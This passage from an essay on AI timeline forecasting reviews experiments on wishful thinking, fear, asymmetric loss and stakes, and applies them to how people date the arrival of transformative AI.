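The next two experiments used short stories about contests, such as two firms bidding for a contract or two parents fighting for custody of a child. Making one side more appealing did not make participants think it was more likely to win. Promising them a ticket for a $75 lottery if that side won slightly raised their estimates of its chances (g = 0.15). In the last experiment, participants estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by more than 20 points in a week. Those promised a lottery ticket if it did gave no higher estimates than those promised one if it didn't. Bar-Hillel and Budescu also offered a prize for accuracy, which may have suppressed any bias.

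### Hope and the choice of evidence

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that desire affects which evidence people think of, but not the probability they assign once the evidence is in front of them. If so, forecasters who all read the same file on AI progress should show little desirability bias. But most real AI forecasts come from people who each search for their own evidence, and those forecasts might show a good deal of it.

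Other experiments that Krizan and Windschitl review give this some support. Klein (1999) asked people to judge who would win a ten-round contest at estimating numbers of dots, and promised them $15 if a particular contestant won. Participants who had no results showed no bias. Those who had heard that a contestant won the first round gave that result more weight when they stood to gain from that contestant winning. People may need some evidence, even if weak, before their hopes bias their predictions.

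Wanting an outcome can also make people pessimistic. Krizan and Windschitl put participants into teams of two and had them estimate their teammate's chances in 20 categories of a trivia contest, with up to $8 at stake. Participants were too optimistic about easy categories, such as fast food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. Overall, they showed no bias towards the teammate. They probably concentrated on the person they wanted to win and forgot that the opponent would find baroque music hard too. An AI enthusiast who does the same would be too optimistic after good results and too pessimistic after bad ones.

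Attention alone might account for some of what looks like hope. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2007), in *Predicting World Cup results*, found that people thought a football team more likely to win when its victory would earn them money. The effect was about as large when they repeated the study without the money and just told participants that one of the teams was "of special interest". If this carries over to AI, people who think about AI all day may expect it sooner whether they look forward to it or dread it. Comparing hopeful forecasters with fearful ones would not reveal this effect, because both groups would shift in the same direction.

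### Sports fans who get feedback

A $5 prize may be too small to create much hope. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, therefore studied people who already cared a great deal. They asked fans of American professional football to predict the winner and winning margin of every game in each of the 17 weeks of the 2008 season, and analyzed predictions from the 386 fans who answered in at least 14 weeks. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins, and could see their own and others' earnings on a website.

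Fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, and those teams won 50% of their games. Fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The difference was still 16 points after Massey and colleagues controlled for bookmakers' expectations, the team's record, how much the fan knew about the team and how much of its previous game the fan had watched. Knowing more about their own team therefore explains little of the fans' bias. The bias was largest for games that could easily go either way, where fans picked their own team about 70% of the time.

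Fans became better over the four-month season at telling which games their team would win, but their bias toward the result they hoped for was as strong at the end as after four weeks. Forecasters of transformative AI have much less feedback to learn from, since they can't check a prediction every week.

The fans were not randomly assigned to teams, so the study can't rule out other differences between a favourite team and the rest as an explanation for their optimism. Massey and colleagues try to address this by showing that fans were more optimistic in the weeks when they wanted a win more. But fans rated this desire after making their predictions, so expecting a win may have made them want it more.

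The other worry is that fans may pick their own team out of loyalty, without expecting it to win. *Is optimism real?*, by Simmons and Massey, tested whether money would make fans more candid by offering either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting a single game. Even for $50, fans were still much more likely than neutral participants to pick their own team. That makes loyalty a less likely explanation, though some fans might give up a chance at $50 rather than bet against their team.

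Picking a winner means guessing an outcome, and the card experiments had already found a bias in guesses of that kind. The predicted margins are more informative for AI timelines because a margin, like a date, is a quantity. They were also biased towards the fans' favourite team, and they did not become more accurate during the season.

### Threatened shocks and losses

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest experimental evidence of wishful thinking, from tests of how people respond to evidence of something unpleasant. In the first four experiments, 1,114 participants had to say which of two types of pattern they saw on a screen. One type meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock or a loss of money within the next eight seconds, and the researchers kept switching which type carried the threat. Participants' answers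 had no effect on whether the shock or loss came, so the best policy was to report what they saw.

In all four experiments, participants were worse at recognising the threatening type.

| Threat | Task | Loss of accuracy on threatening patterns, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Say which way a briefly flashed pattern tilts | 4.1 |
| Loss of 10p or £5 | The same | 16.5 |
| Loss of £1 | Judge which way a series of eight patterns leans overall | 4.3 |
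| Loss of £1 | Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | 8.5 |

On average, participants correctly identified 78.1% of the safe patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. The researchers also replicated the basic shock result with 50 new people.

Engelmann and colleagues explain the bias with a simple model, in which people choose a belief by weighing its comfort against the cost of being wrong and the difficulty of fooling themselves. Let W be the amount of wishful thinking, measured as the difference in a person's belief in the correct answer between safe and threatening patterns. With B for the accuracy bonus, the model gives

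W = 2σqZ / (B + 2λ)

where Z is how bad the shock is, q is the chance of a shock after a threatening pattern, σ is how much the person suffers from anticipating it, and λ is how hard it is to bend the belief, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore increase with the size of the threat, and decrease with clearer evidence and with higher pay for accuracy.

Only the prediction about evidence held in every experiment. The bias was greater when the patterns were harder to tell apart. In the shock experiment, it was statistically significant only for the hardest patterns, where it reached about 8 points. Evidence about AI timelines is much more ambiguous than a tilted pattern, so this result suggests that it leaves plenty of room for wishful thinking.

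The size of the threat made little difference. Participants said they felt more anxious about losing £5 than 10p, but the fifty-fold larger loss raised wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. If AI forecasts work the same way, a forecaster who expects to lose her job to AI might be about as biased by wishful thinking as one who expects AI to end civilisation.

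Paying for accuracy did not generally help either. Bonuses up to 200 times larger made people concentrate harder and take longer, but did not improve accuracy or reduce the bias in the first three experiments. The dot task was different because participants could get the right answer by counting. In a draft of the same paper, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022) report that 38% of participants sometimes counted the dots. When the bonus was high, these participants took about a third longer and became more accurate and less prone to wishful thinking. Those who never counted did not improve. Paying for accurate AI forecasts would presumably reduce wishful thinking where forecasters can find out more by working harder, but do little where the evidence stays ambiguous however long they look at it.

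The shock experiment also measured probabilities and, unlike the card games, found the bias in them too. Participants gave an average probability of 48.6% that they had seen a threatening pattern, when the true rate was 50%. For a forecaster with a constant yearly chance of AI and a median 20 years away, a drop of that size in the 20-year probability would delay the median by less than a year. The first experiment with monetary losses suggests a larger effect. Its 16.5-point gap means participants chose the threatening answer about 8 points less often than they should have. Taking 8 points off the 20-year probability would delay the median by just over five years. This is only a rough guide to scale, because choosing between two patterns is different from giving a probability, and dreading a shock in the next eight seconds is not much like dreading AI in the 2040s.

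In a fifth experiment, with 600 participants, Engelmann and colleagues described the same kind of monetary outcome as either a loss or a gain. Participants again showed wishful thinking about losses, but they were pessimistic about gains and less likely to recognise the pattern that could win them money. In earlier work on gains, Mayraz (2011) reported wishful thinking, but Huseynov and colleagues (2022) found pessimism when they tried to replicate his result.

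The evidence therefore gives more reason to expect dates that are too late from people who fear AI than dates that are too early from people who look forward to it. People who fear AI might give late dates because an early one is frightening, unless fear also makes the event seem more likely. The case for an effect of hope is weaker, although the football fans suggest that strong, long-standing hopes may affect forecasts differently from the hope of winning a pound.

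### The Maes-Garreau law

The best-known claim about wishful thinking in technology forecasts is that people expect the technologies they long for to arrive just in time for them to benefit. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, stated this as a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. He named it after Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, and the journalist Joel Garreau.

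Maes had noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers, or "uploading". They expected a superhuman AI to make this possible, so they only had to live until somebody built one. In a 1993 talk in Austria, she compared the dates people had publicly predicted for uploading with the years they would turn seventy. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Kelly quotes, the years matched for every one of them.

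Nobody can check this, because Maes neither published the talk nor kept the data. Kelly made a new chart of all the predictions he could find of the singularity, the moment when superhuman AI changes the world beyond recognition. About half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming that forecasters live to 100.

Kelly's law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point", which is the last date a forecaster could live to see. This is much weaker than what Maes reported. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 satisfies Kelly's law by naming any date in the next fifty years, but she matches Maes's pattern only if the date is near the end of that period. Kelly's chart barely supports even the weaker claim, since only half of its predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime, and that assumes a lifespan of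 100, which few people reach.

Kelly's other explanation is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they predict that whatever they can imagine will happen before they die. If that is the reason, the law should apply to dreaded technologies as much as to wanted ones, and it would not be a desirability bias.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stronger version on a larger set of forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some sort of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if there was one, and the median answer if the source was a group of experts. If a forecaster dated only a partial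 AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of that date. An earlier post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, had found 6 out of 37 (16%), with most of the others decades away from the estimated date of death.

Even 22% could arise by coincidence, without forecasters thinking about their own deaths. If everybody predicted AI in twenty years, whatever their age, and expected to live to 80, the predictions of everyone between 55 and 65 would fall within five years of their expected death. Many actual predictions were close to twenty years. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts.

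Comparing predicted dates with forecasters' ages avoids the coincidence. If forecasters expected AI at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, which uses a later version of the dataset, reports a correlation of −0.017, so older forecasters did not expect AI much sooner than younger ones.

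The dataset consists largely of people who chose to make their views public, and people may be more inclined to do that if they think AI is coming soon. Armstrong also had to use a lot of judgement to convert the predictions into single dates. These problems could bias the average date, but they seem unlikely to hide a strong relationship with age.

AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for other technologies. If the motive is to escape death, it should affect forecasts of technologies that could prevent death, such as uploading and perhaps the singularity. Human-level AI would not obviously save anyone. The distinction is sensible, but it means the law might hold mainly for technologies like uploading, where the only data were Maes's and have been lost.

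AI Impacts also takes the failure of the law as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence AI forecasts. It is some evidence, but mostly against the influence of one particular wish, the hope of personal survival. Someone might also want AI for cheap energy, scientific discovery or a successful career. If such hopes brought everyone's predicted dates forward by ten years regardless of age, the correlation between age and predicted date would not change.

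AI Impacts proposes a more direct check, which is whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. A positive correlation would be hard to interpret, because people who think AI is both close and beneficial are especially likely to choose to work on it. A negative correlation would be harder to reconcile with the theory that forecasters predict what they hope for. There is a weak hint of one in the ESPAI, where respondents who studied in Asia gave earlier dates and had more pessimistic expectations.

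## Severity and the cost of being wrong: do feared events seem nearer?

Pessimists who give early dates might be showing a severity effect, judging AI more likely to arrive soon because it would be so bad. But fear can also lead to an early date without changing what someone believes. Suppose an adviser gives AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and then becomes convinced that it could kill many people. She might raise her estimate to 45%. She might still believe 30% but tell her minister 45%, because she thinks a figure that is too low would do more harm than one that is too high. Or she might believe 30%, say 30%, and still recommend having defences ready by 2030. Only the change of belief is strictly a severity effect, but in all three cases she looks to an outsider like someone who expects AI soon.

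Plans are an especially poor guide to beliefs. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that frightened people neglect probabilities and exaggerate the benefits of preventive measures. A government that spends heavily on protection against AI may have no particular opinion about when AI will arrive.

### When an underestimate costs more

In *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (1994), a review of earlier research, the psychologist Elke Weber explains many apparent severity effects by asymmetric loss, where an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other. In her example, a doctor tells a patient that there is a "slight chance" of skin cancer. A patient who underestimates the probability may skip check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it has a few unnecessary check-ups and then feels relieved.

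*Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Weber and Hilton, 1990) reports that people who considered themselves equally likely to get skin cancer and stomach trouble took "slight chance" to mean a higher probability when it referred to skin cancer. But severity reliably raised the numbers only in medical scenarios borrowed from an earlier study, where the most serious outcome was a side effect of a flu vaccination that the patient could still refuse.

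Asymmetric loss also affects estimates of quantities other than probabilities. Weber describes an experiment in which people judged the true value of a used car, acting for either the buyer or the seller. In her illustration, a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. Giving the mechanic's opinion 70% of the weight produces an estimate of $2,150. A buyer worries more that the higher figure is wrong, and might shift another 25 percentage points of weight to the lower one, which gives $2,025. A seller might do the reverse and get $2,275. Their estimates of the true price differ by $250, although they have the same evidence and trust the same people. Two people who read the same pair of AI forecasts could disagree about the date for the same reason.

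Weber expects this only when the quantity is uncertain and one kind of error is worse than the other. AI arrival dates are uncertain enough. Whether one error is worse depends on who is forecasting and what people will do with the forecast.

### Poisoned apples

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether severity raises probability estimates when everyone can see the same evidence. Participants saw a plan of an orchard, a grid of 2,236 cells in two colours, one of which marked trees with bad apples. They estimated the chance that the farmer's young daughter would get a bad apple if she picked from a tree at random. A randomly chosen group read that the bad apples were sour, and the rest read that they were fatally poisonous.

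Participants gave higher estimates for poisonous apples than for sour ones in all three versions of the experiment, which had 73, 100 and 227 usable participants. The test statistics imply an average gap of about five percentage points in the first version and about three in the other two. Greater care over a more serious question doesn't explain the gap, because the higher estimates were less accurate when fewer than 5% of the trees were bad. In that case, participants who read about sour apples guessed 13% on average, and those who read about poisonous ones guessed even higher.

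The next experiment kept the apples poisonous and varied whether the farmer could still protect his daughter. Half of the 192 participants read that he had run out of ways to keep her out of the orchard. The other half read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt her, and wanted an estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about three points higher. The apples were equally deadly in both versions, so dread of the outcome can't account for the difference. But an underestimate could do harm only in the second version, where the farmer was going to act on it.

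Harris and colleagues then used a different scenario, in which debris could fall from aircraft at a proposed air force training site. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for the participant's judgement. It made no significant difference when no other site was available. The difference between these two results was not statistically significant in the ordinary test, but a test of the exact pattern the researchers had predicted did support them. It is therefore plausible, but not firmly established, that control matters.

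Harris and colleagues conclude that people raise their estimates of bad outcomes to guard against the more serious mistake, not because bad outcomes intrinsically seem more likely. If the same thing happened with AI, forecast dates would shift modestly. For a forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance and has a median 20 years away, adding three to five percentage points to the 20-year probability would make the median about two years earlier.

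The experiments recorded only participants' answers, so they can't show whether beliefs changed too. A bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese (1999) provides some evidence that beliefs can change. Pairs of people negotiated over a used truck, and each person privately wrote down a guess of the worst price the other would accept. These guesses were too optimistic even though the opponent never saw them. When the pairs revealed their limits, some participants still believed their guesses and decided that their opponents were lying. An adviser who regularly gives early dates to be safe might similarly come to believe them.

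Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people overestimate the chance of an event because it is severe or because it is rare. Weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe weather, and radiographers the chance that growths were malignant, but both outcomes are also rarer than the alternatives. The same ambiguity applies to expert estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

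### Strong feelings and shrinking intervals

A different theory predicts that high stakes make any event seem more likely, whether people want it or fear it. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) proposed that people with a stake in an outcome mistake the arousal they feel for a sign that the outcome is likely. He reported four studies in support, including one of football fans. If he were right, enthusiasts and pessimists would both expect transformative AI too soon, which is the opposite of what psychological distance predicts.

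The theory has not held up well. De Molière and Harris (2016) failed to reproduce the effect, and their combined analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect, according to FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in a database of replications. There is currently little reason to adjust AI forecasts for this effect.

Fear might also directly affect how people perceive time. *Looming losses in future time perception*, by Bilgin and LeBoeuf, reports several experiments in which consumers perceived future intervals ending in a loss as shorter than equal intervals ending in a gain. Feared events seem nearer in this sense, but only the feeling of distance changed, not the date.

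That feeling could still change the plan. If fifteen years seems short, it's natural to start preparing now.

### Why people sometimes play threats down

These results seem to conflict with the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, in which people were worse at recognising patterns that threatened them with a shock or a loss. An experiment by Pruitt and Hoge (1965) had a similar result. Participants watched a series of flashes from two lights and estimated the chance that a particular light would flash next. They gave lower probabilities the more money they stood to lose if it did. However, participants may reasonably have doubted that the experimenters would take money from them.

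Differences in control could explain much of the conflict. Engelmann's participants could do nothing about the shock, so underestimating the threat put them in no more danger and may have made the wait more bearable. In the orchard, a child could die if her father relied on an underestimate. But control can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the orchard and debris experiments who read that nobody could act did not play down the danger. They were reading about fictional strangers, and perhaps people need to be in some danger themselves before a comforting belief becomes attractive.

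If this is right, fear of AI should tend to make forecasts too early among people who can act on an early warning, such as officials and safety researchers, and too late among people who can't, such as an office worker who expects to lose her job and sees no way to prevent it. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI forecasts, and a survey that mixed the two groups could find an average effect near zero.

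### Choosing a date to plan for

Asymmetric loss can lead people with identical beliefs to choose very different dates. For example, an official has to decide when her country's defences against AI should be ready. She thinks AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, so her median arrival date is 13.5 years away. She also thinks each year of being caught unprepared would be four times as bad as each year of being ready too soon.

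Suppose she considers making the planning date one year later. If AI arrives before the date, she has an extra year of being unprepared, which costs 4 units. If it arrives after the date, she avoids a year of unnecessary readiness, which saves 1 unit. Let F be the probability that AI arrives before the planning date. The best date is the one where the expected cost of waiting another year equals the expected saving:

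4 × F = 1 × (1 − F)

This gives F = 1/5, so she should plan for the 20th percentile of her distribution, the date by which she gives AI a 20% chance of having arrived. More generally, if being late costs k times as much as being early, the best date is where F = 1/(1 + k). At a 5% yearly chance, the 20th percentile is t years away, where

t = ln 0.8 / ln 0.95 ≈ 4.4

The same belief leads to very different dates as the costs change.

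| Cost of a year too late, compared with a year too early | Percentile to plan for | Years away at a 5% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as much | 10th | 2.1 |
| Four times as much | 20th | 4.4 |
| The same | 50th | 13.5 |
| A quarter as much | 80th | 31.4 |

The last row might describe a scientist deciding when to close a laboratory that AI will make obsolete, if closing it too soon would be much worse than keeping it open too long.

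Planning for 4.4 years is sensible for the official. But if she tells a journalist that AI is "about four years away", someone who takes this as her median will infer a yearly chance of about 15%, three times what she believes. Her belief hasn't changed, so the date she states is now nine years earlier than her median. If the journalist asked for a median, that whole gap is distortion in her answer.

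The rule assumes that harm rises steadily with each year of error, which would be wrong if one unprepared month were enough for a catastrophe. Different plans also need different dates. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and about a one-in-five chance of it within five years. An official who shared his forecast, and for whom each year late was four times as bad as each year early, would therefore aim to be ready in about five years. Ord also considers whether to write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. The one-in-five chance that AI comes first removes only a fifth of the book's expected value, so it may well be worth writing.

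Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival than the probabilities alone would justify. He is less sure that this applies to people who already work on AI risk full time, since they may have gone beyond hedging against early arrival to betting on it.

### Who benefits from an early date?

Public forecasters also have money and reputation at stake. Critics of short timelines argued in 2019 that these incentives make published dates too early. Funders like projects that promise large results soon. The neuroscientist Henry Markram, for example, said in 2009 that his team could simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union later gave a very large grant to the Human Brain Project, which he founded. Fear of a rival can have the same effect, because a government that believes another country is close to AI has a reason to fund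 its own researchers so that they build it first.

The critics also blamed the way AI researchers treat sceptics. When Gary Marcus, a psychologist, complained that deep learning (the method behind most modern AI) could not reason properly, some researchers told him to propose an alternative or raise his concerns within the field. Neither response addresses whether he was right. If people may doubt one route to AI only after proposing another, the public will hear much more about possible routes than about doubts that they will work.

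There are several good objections to this argument.

- **Incentives to give late dates.** Researchers remember the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and some fear another one. Well-known researchers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun were publicly saying at the time that general AI was far away. It can also pay to say that general AI is distant but that today's narrower systems will be very valuable, since this attracts funding without causing alarm.
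- **Forecasters with nothing to sell.** Many people who expected AI soon worked at non-profits. The critics replied that think tanks and universities also benefit when a technology seems dangerous, because more people want their advice. That's a fair point, but an incentive this widespread no longer helps much in deciding whom to distrust.
- **Motive and accuracy.** A founder who profits from saying "ten years" may still be right. One person sympathetic to the critics in 2019 wrote six years later that she had badly underestimated AI's practical impact, and that its promoters had been right about the direction.

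Secrecy makes the dispute harder to settle. Some forecasters with early dates don't fully explain their reasoning, because describing which techniques might be combined could help somebody build a dangerous system sooner. Outsiders then can't tell whether these forecasters have good private reasons or none. Forecasters could partly address this by publishing their whole probability distribution and saying how much of it rests on arguments they are withholding.

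The incentive argument is therefore a reason to check public dates against forecasters' track records, but we can't use it to work out how many years to adjust those dates by. It also leaves out an innocent reason for talking about early dates. Ord points out that AI promoters and people worried about extinction both focus on the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, even if they think it unlikely. More conservative commentators say that ten to twenty years is more likely than two or three, and on Ord's own distribution both groups are right.

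### The pressure to sound moderate

Forecasting an early date also risks the forecaster's reputation. Ord remarks that the public treats a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects this to hurt Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI transforming the world within a few years. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of it by then, and his median is 2030. If 2028 passes without such AI, many people will probably think he was wrong, although he considered that the more likely outcome.

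Forecasters can make themselves hard to prove wrong by using vague phrases such as "possibly quite soon". Weber cites a survey in which most people preferred to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them to others in words. Forecasters can also choose a later, more respectable date, which would bias public forecasts later, the opposite of the effect of seeking funding.

A survey of experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, may show this pressure. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely such minds were to exist by 2040. Participants also guessed the median answer of the other experts in their own group, and part of their pay depended on how accurate that guess was.

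| Group | Participants | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their peers by 18 percentage points (p = 0.01). If people who expect digital minds soon tend to keep quiet about it, their colleagues will think that view is rarer than it is.

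Caviola and Saad offer this as one explanation among several. Participants may have thought that they had special insight, or that their colleagues were generally too cautious. The survey may also have attracted people who forecast unusually early dates. In that case, the AI experts could have been right about their profession and wrong only about who answered the survey. This kind of selection seems at least as likely as silence, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through organisations interested in digital minds.

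Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 33%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants may have shared a rough idea of what experts think and applied it to their own group. People who forecast early dates could have helped create that idea by keeping quiet, but older surveys or news reports could have done so too.

The survey also asked about consciousness, so it is an indirect guide to forecasts of AI's abilities. Someone might readily tell colleagues that machines will do all office work by 2035 but hesitate to say that machines will have feelings. The professional forecasters erred in the opposite direction from the AI experts, guessing twice their group's actual median. There were only seven of them, so this could easily be chance, but a general reluctance to name early dates would not explain it.

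## When high stakes are a good reason to change the date

Someone who gives a later date for a radical event than for a modest one may be reasoning well. A radical event may need more things to go right, and events like it may have been rare. People who expect it may also pay to speed it up or try to stop it. A study that doesn't account for these possibilities can't measure how much of a stakes effect is distortion, meaning the part that the evidence does not justify.

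### More things have to go right

An event can't be more likely than any of the things it requires. If a machine that replaces all workers has to be clever, cheap and able to do physical work, it can't arrive before a clever machine does. The argument for a later date is that the radical event requires everything the modest one does, plus something extra that isn't certain to follow.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give a detailed example in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, written for an Open Philanthropy contest about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones had happened.

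| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
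| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

On these figures, the software alone has a 24% chance of being developed. That falls to about 1% if it must also be cheap and have robot bodies and enough chips and power.

How far an extra step moves the date depends on when work on it can begin. Suppose the software has a 5% chance of arriving each year, so its median is 13.5 years away. Robots have a 10% chance of arriving each year, but nobody can start on them until the software exists. The chance that at least one of the two is still missing after t years is 2 × 0.95^t − 0.9^t, which falls to one half after about 24 years, so that is the median for having both. If engineers can work on both from the start, the median is between 17 and 18 years away. If they have to wait but the software raises the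 robots' chance to 50% a year, the median is just under 16 years away.

The main objection is that people can make almost anything look impossible by splitting it into enough steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* presents this argument, which comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a combined chance of 35%, but a cautious forecaster who lowers each to 80% gets 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low figure. They reply that their steps don't assume any particular route to AI, and that they imagined the earlier steps succeeding when they estimated the later ones. For example, they assumed that a world on track for such AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today.

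It's hard to make that adjustment fully. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy to build, with each of ten steps 95% likely to succeed, or hard, with each 65% likely. Each step is 80% likely on average, and multiplying ten of those gives 11%. But the correct chance that all ten succeed is about 31%, the average of 60% if AI is easy and 1% if it's hard. Nine successes in a row would be strong evidence that AI is easy, so the forecaster should then give the tenth step a 94% chance rather than 80%.

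Even a correct calculation of this kind justifies a later date only for an event that requires more things to happen. Ruth and Tomas had the same list of 1,000 tasks, so the event Tomas was forecasting required nothing more than Ruth's did.

### Radical change has been rare

If transformative AI has to be as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, there have been about two comparable changes in 10,000 years, which suggests a 2% chance per century. Forecasters who start from this low figure assume that such changes form a meaningful class and that AI belongs to it. They should then move away from the figure only as far as the specific evidence about AI warrants.

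For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together two groups in April and May 2023: 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived, which has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Neither starting point is obviously the right one.

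The choice of unit matters too. Under a rule due to the mathematician Laplace, if n attempts have all failed and we know nothing else, the chance that the next m attempts also fail is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

This equals one half when m is n + 1, so the median comes when the total number of attempts has roughly doubled. If each year since the first AI conference in 1956 counts as one attempt, there have been 70 attempts and the median is 71 years away. If each year of work by each researcher counts as one attempt, and the total number of attempts doubles every decade, the median is about ten years away.

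Someone who believes upheavals are rare can also keep an early date for the machine and doubt that it would cause one. The sceptics seem to have done something like this. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 90%, against 88% in the concerned group. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the sceptics' median answer was 2450, with three answering "never", and the concerned group's median was 2045.

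The sceptics expected a gap between the arrival of powerful AI and its consequences because they thought some important tasks would still need humans, robots would lag behind software, and society would adopt AI slowly. They also gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Two groups with similar probabilities for 2100 could still expect different dates within the century, but most of the 405-year gap seems to come from disagreement about what the technology would do.

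### People pay for it or try to stop it

High stakes can make an event happen sooner by attracting money. For this to justify an earlier date, investors have to believe the stakes are high, and their money has to buy faster progress. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AI's power to transform society creates pressure to develop it first. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued similarly in 1993 that people would do anything to be the first to build superintelligent machines.

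A forecaster who concludes that AI will end paid work has no reason to expect more funding unless investors conclude the same. She also risks counting the same money twice, because a trend based on ten years of rising investment already reflects a lot of excitement about the stakes. And money can't remove every obstacle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought chips would become at most about a hundred times more cost-efficient within 15 years, partly because energy efficiency was approaching physical limits.

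High stakes can also delay an event by attracting opposition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to act once machines that can think and talk become cheap and people fear for their jobs. They also think that a country losing the race might start a war, and that an early, expensive AGI might advise humans to slow down. They put the chances of avoiding these delays at 70%, 90% and 70%, which gives a 44% chance of avoiding all three. A forecaster who accepted these figures, and would otherwise give AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2043, should lower that to about 26%, which would be a large effect of stakes without any distortion.

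But governments that fear a rival's AI have a reason not to restrain their own. A law might restrict how companies use AI but leave research alone, which would delay the consequences but not the capability. Opposition may also come too late to affect the first machines, because investors can respond to a forecast, while many voters may not respond until they see machines doing their jobs. High stakes could then justify an earlier date for the first impressive systems and a later one for the automation of all work.

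### When the date changes the stakes

The date a forecaster expects can also influence how high she thinks the stakes are. An early date leaves little time to prepare and makes her more likely to live through the consequences, so she may reasonably think that more is at stake.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that timelines seemed to be an important source of disagreement about risk. One sceptic said his view of the extinction risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd century or later. The researchers also asked for the chance that AI would cause at least one of three disasters: human extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in well-being.

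| Period | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Next thousand years as a whole | 40% | 30% |

Over a thousand years, the two groups see fairly similar levels of danger and differ mainly in when they expect the harm. A survey that stopped at 2100 would suggest that one group saw far more danger than the other. The similarity over the longer period is weak evidence against fear as the cause of the concerned group's early dates, because there were only 22 participants and the organisers had chosen them for their disagreement about risk. The concerned group also thought the worst outcome much more likely, with a median probability of 12% that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% among the sceptics.

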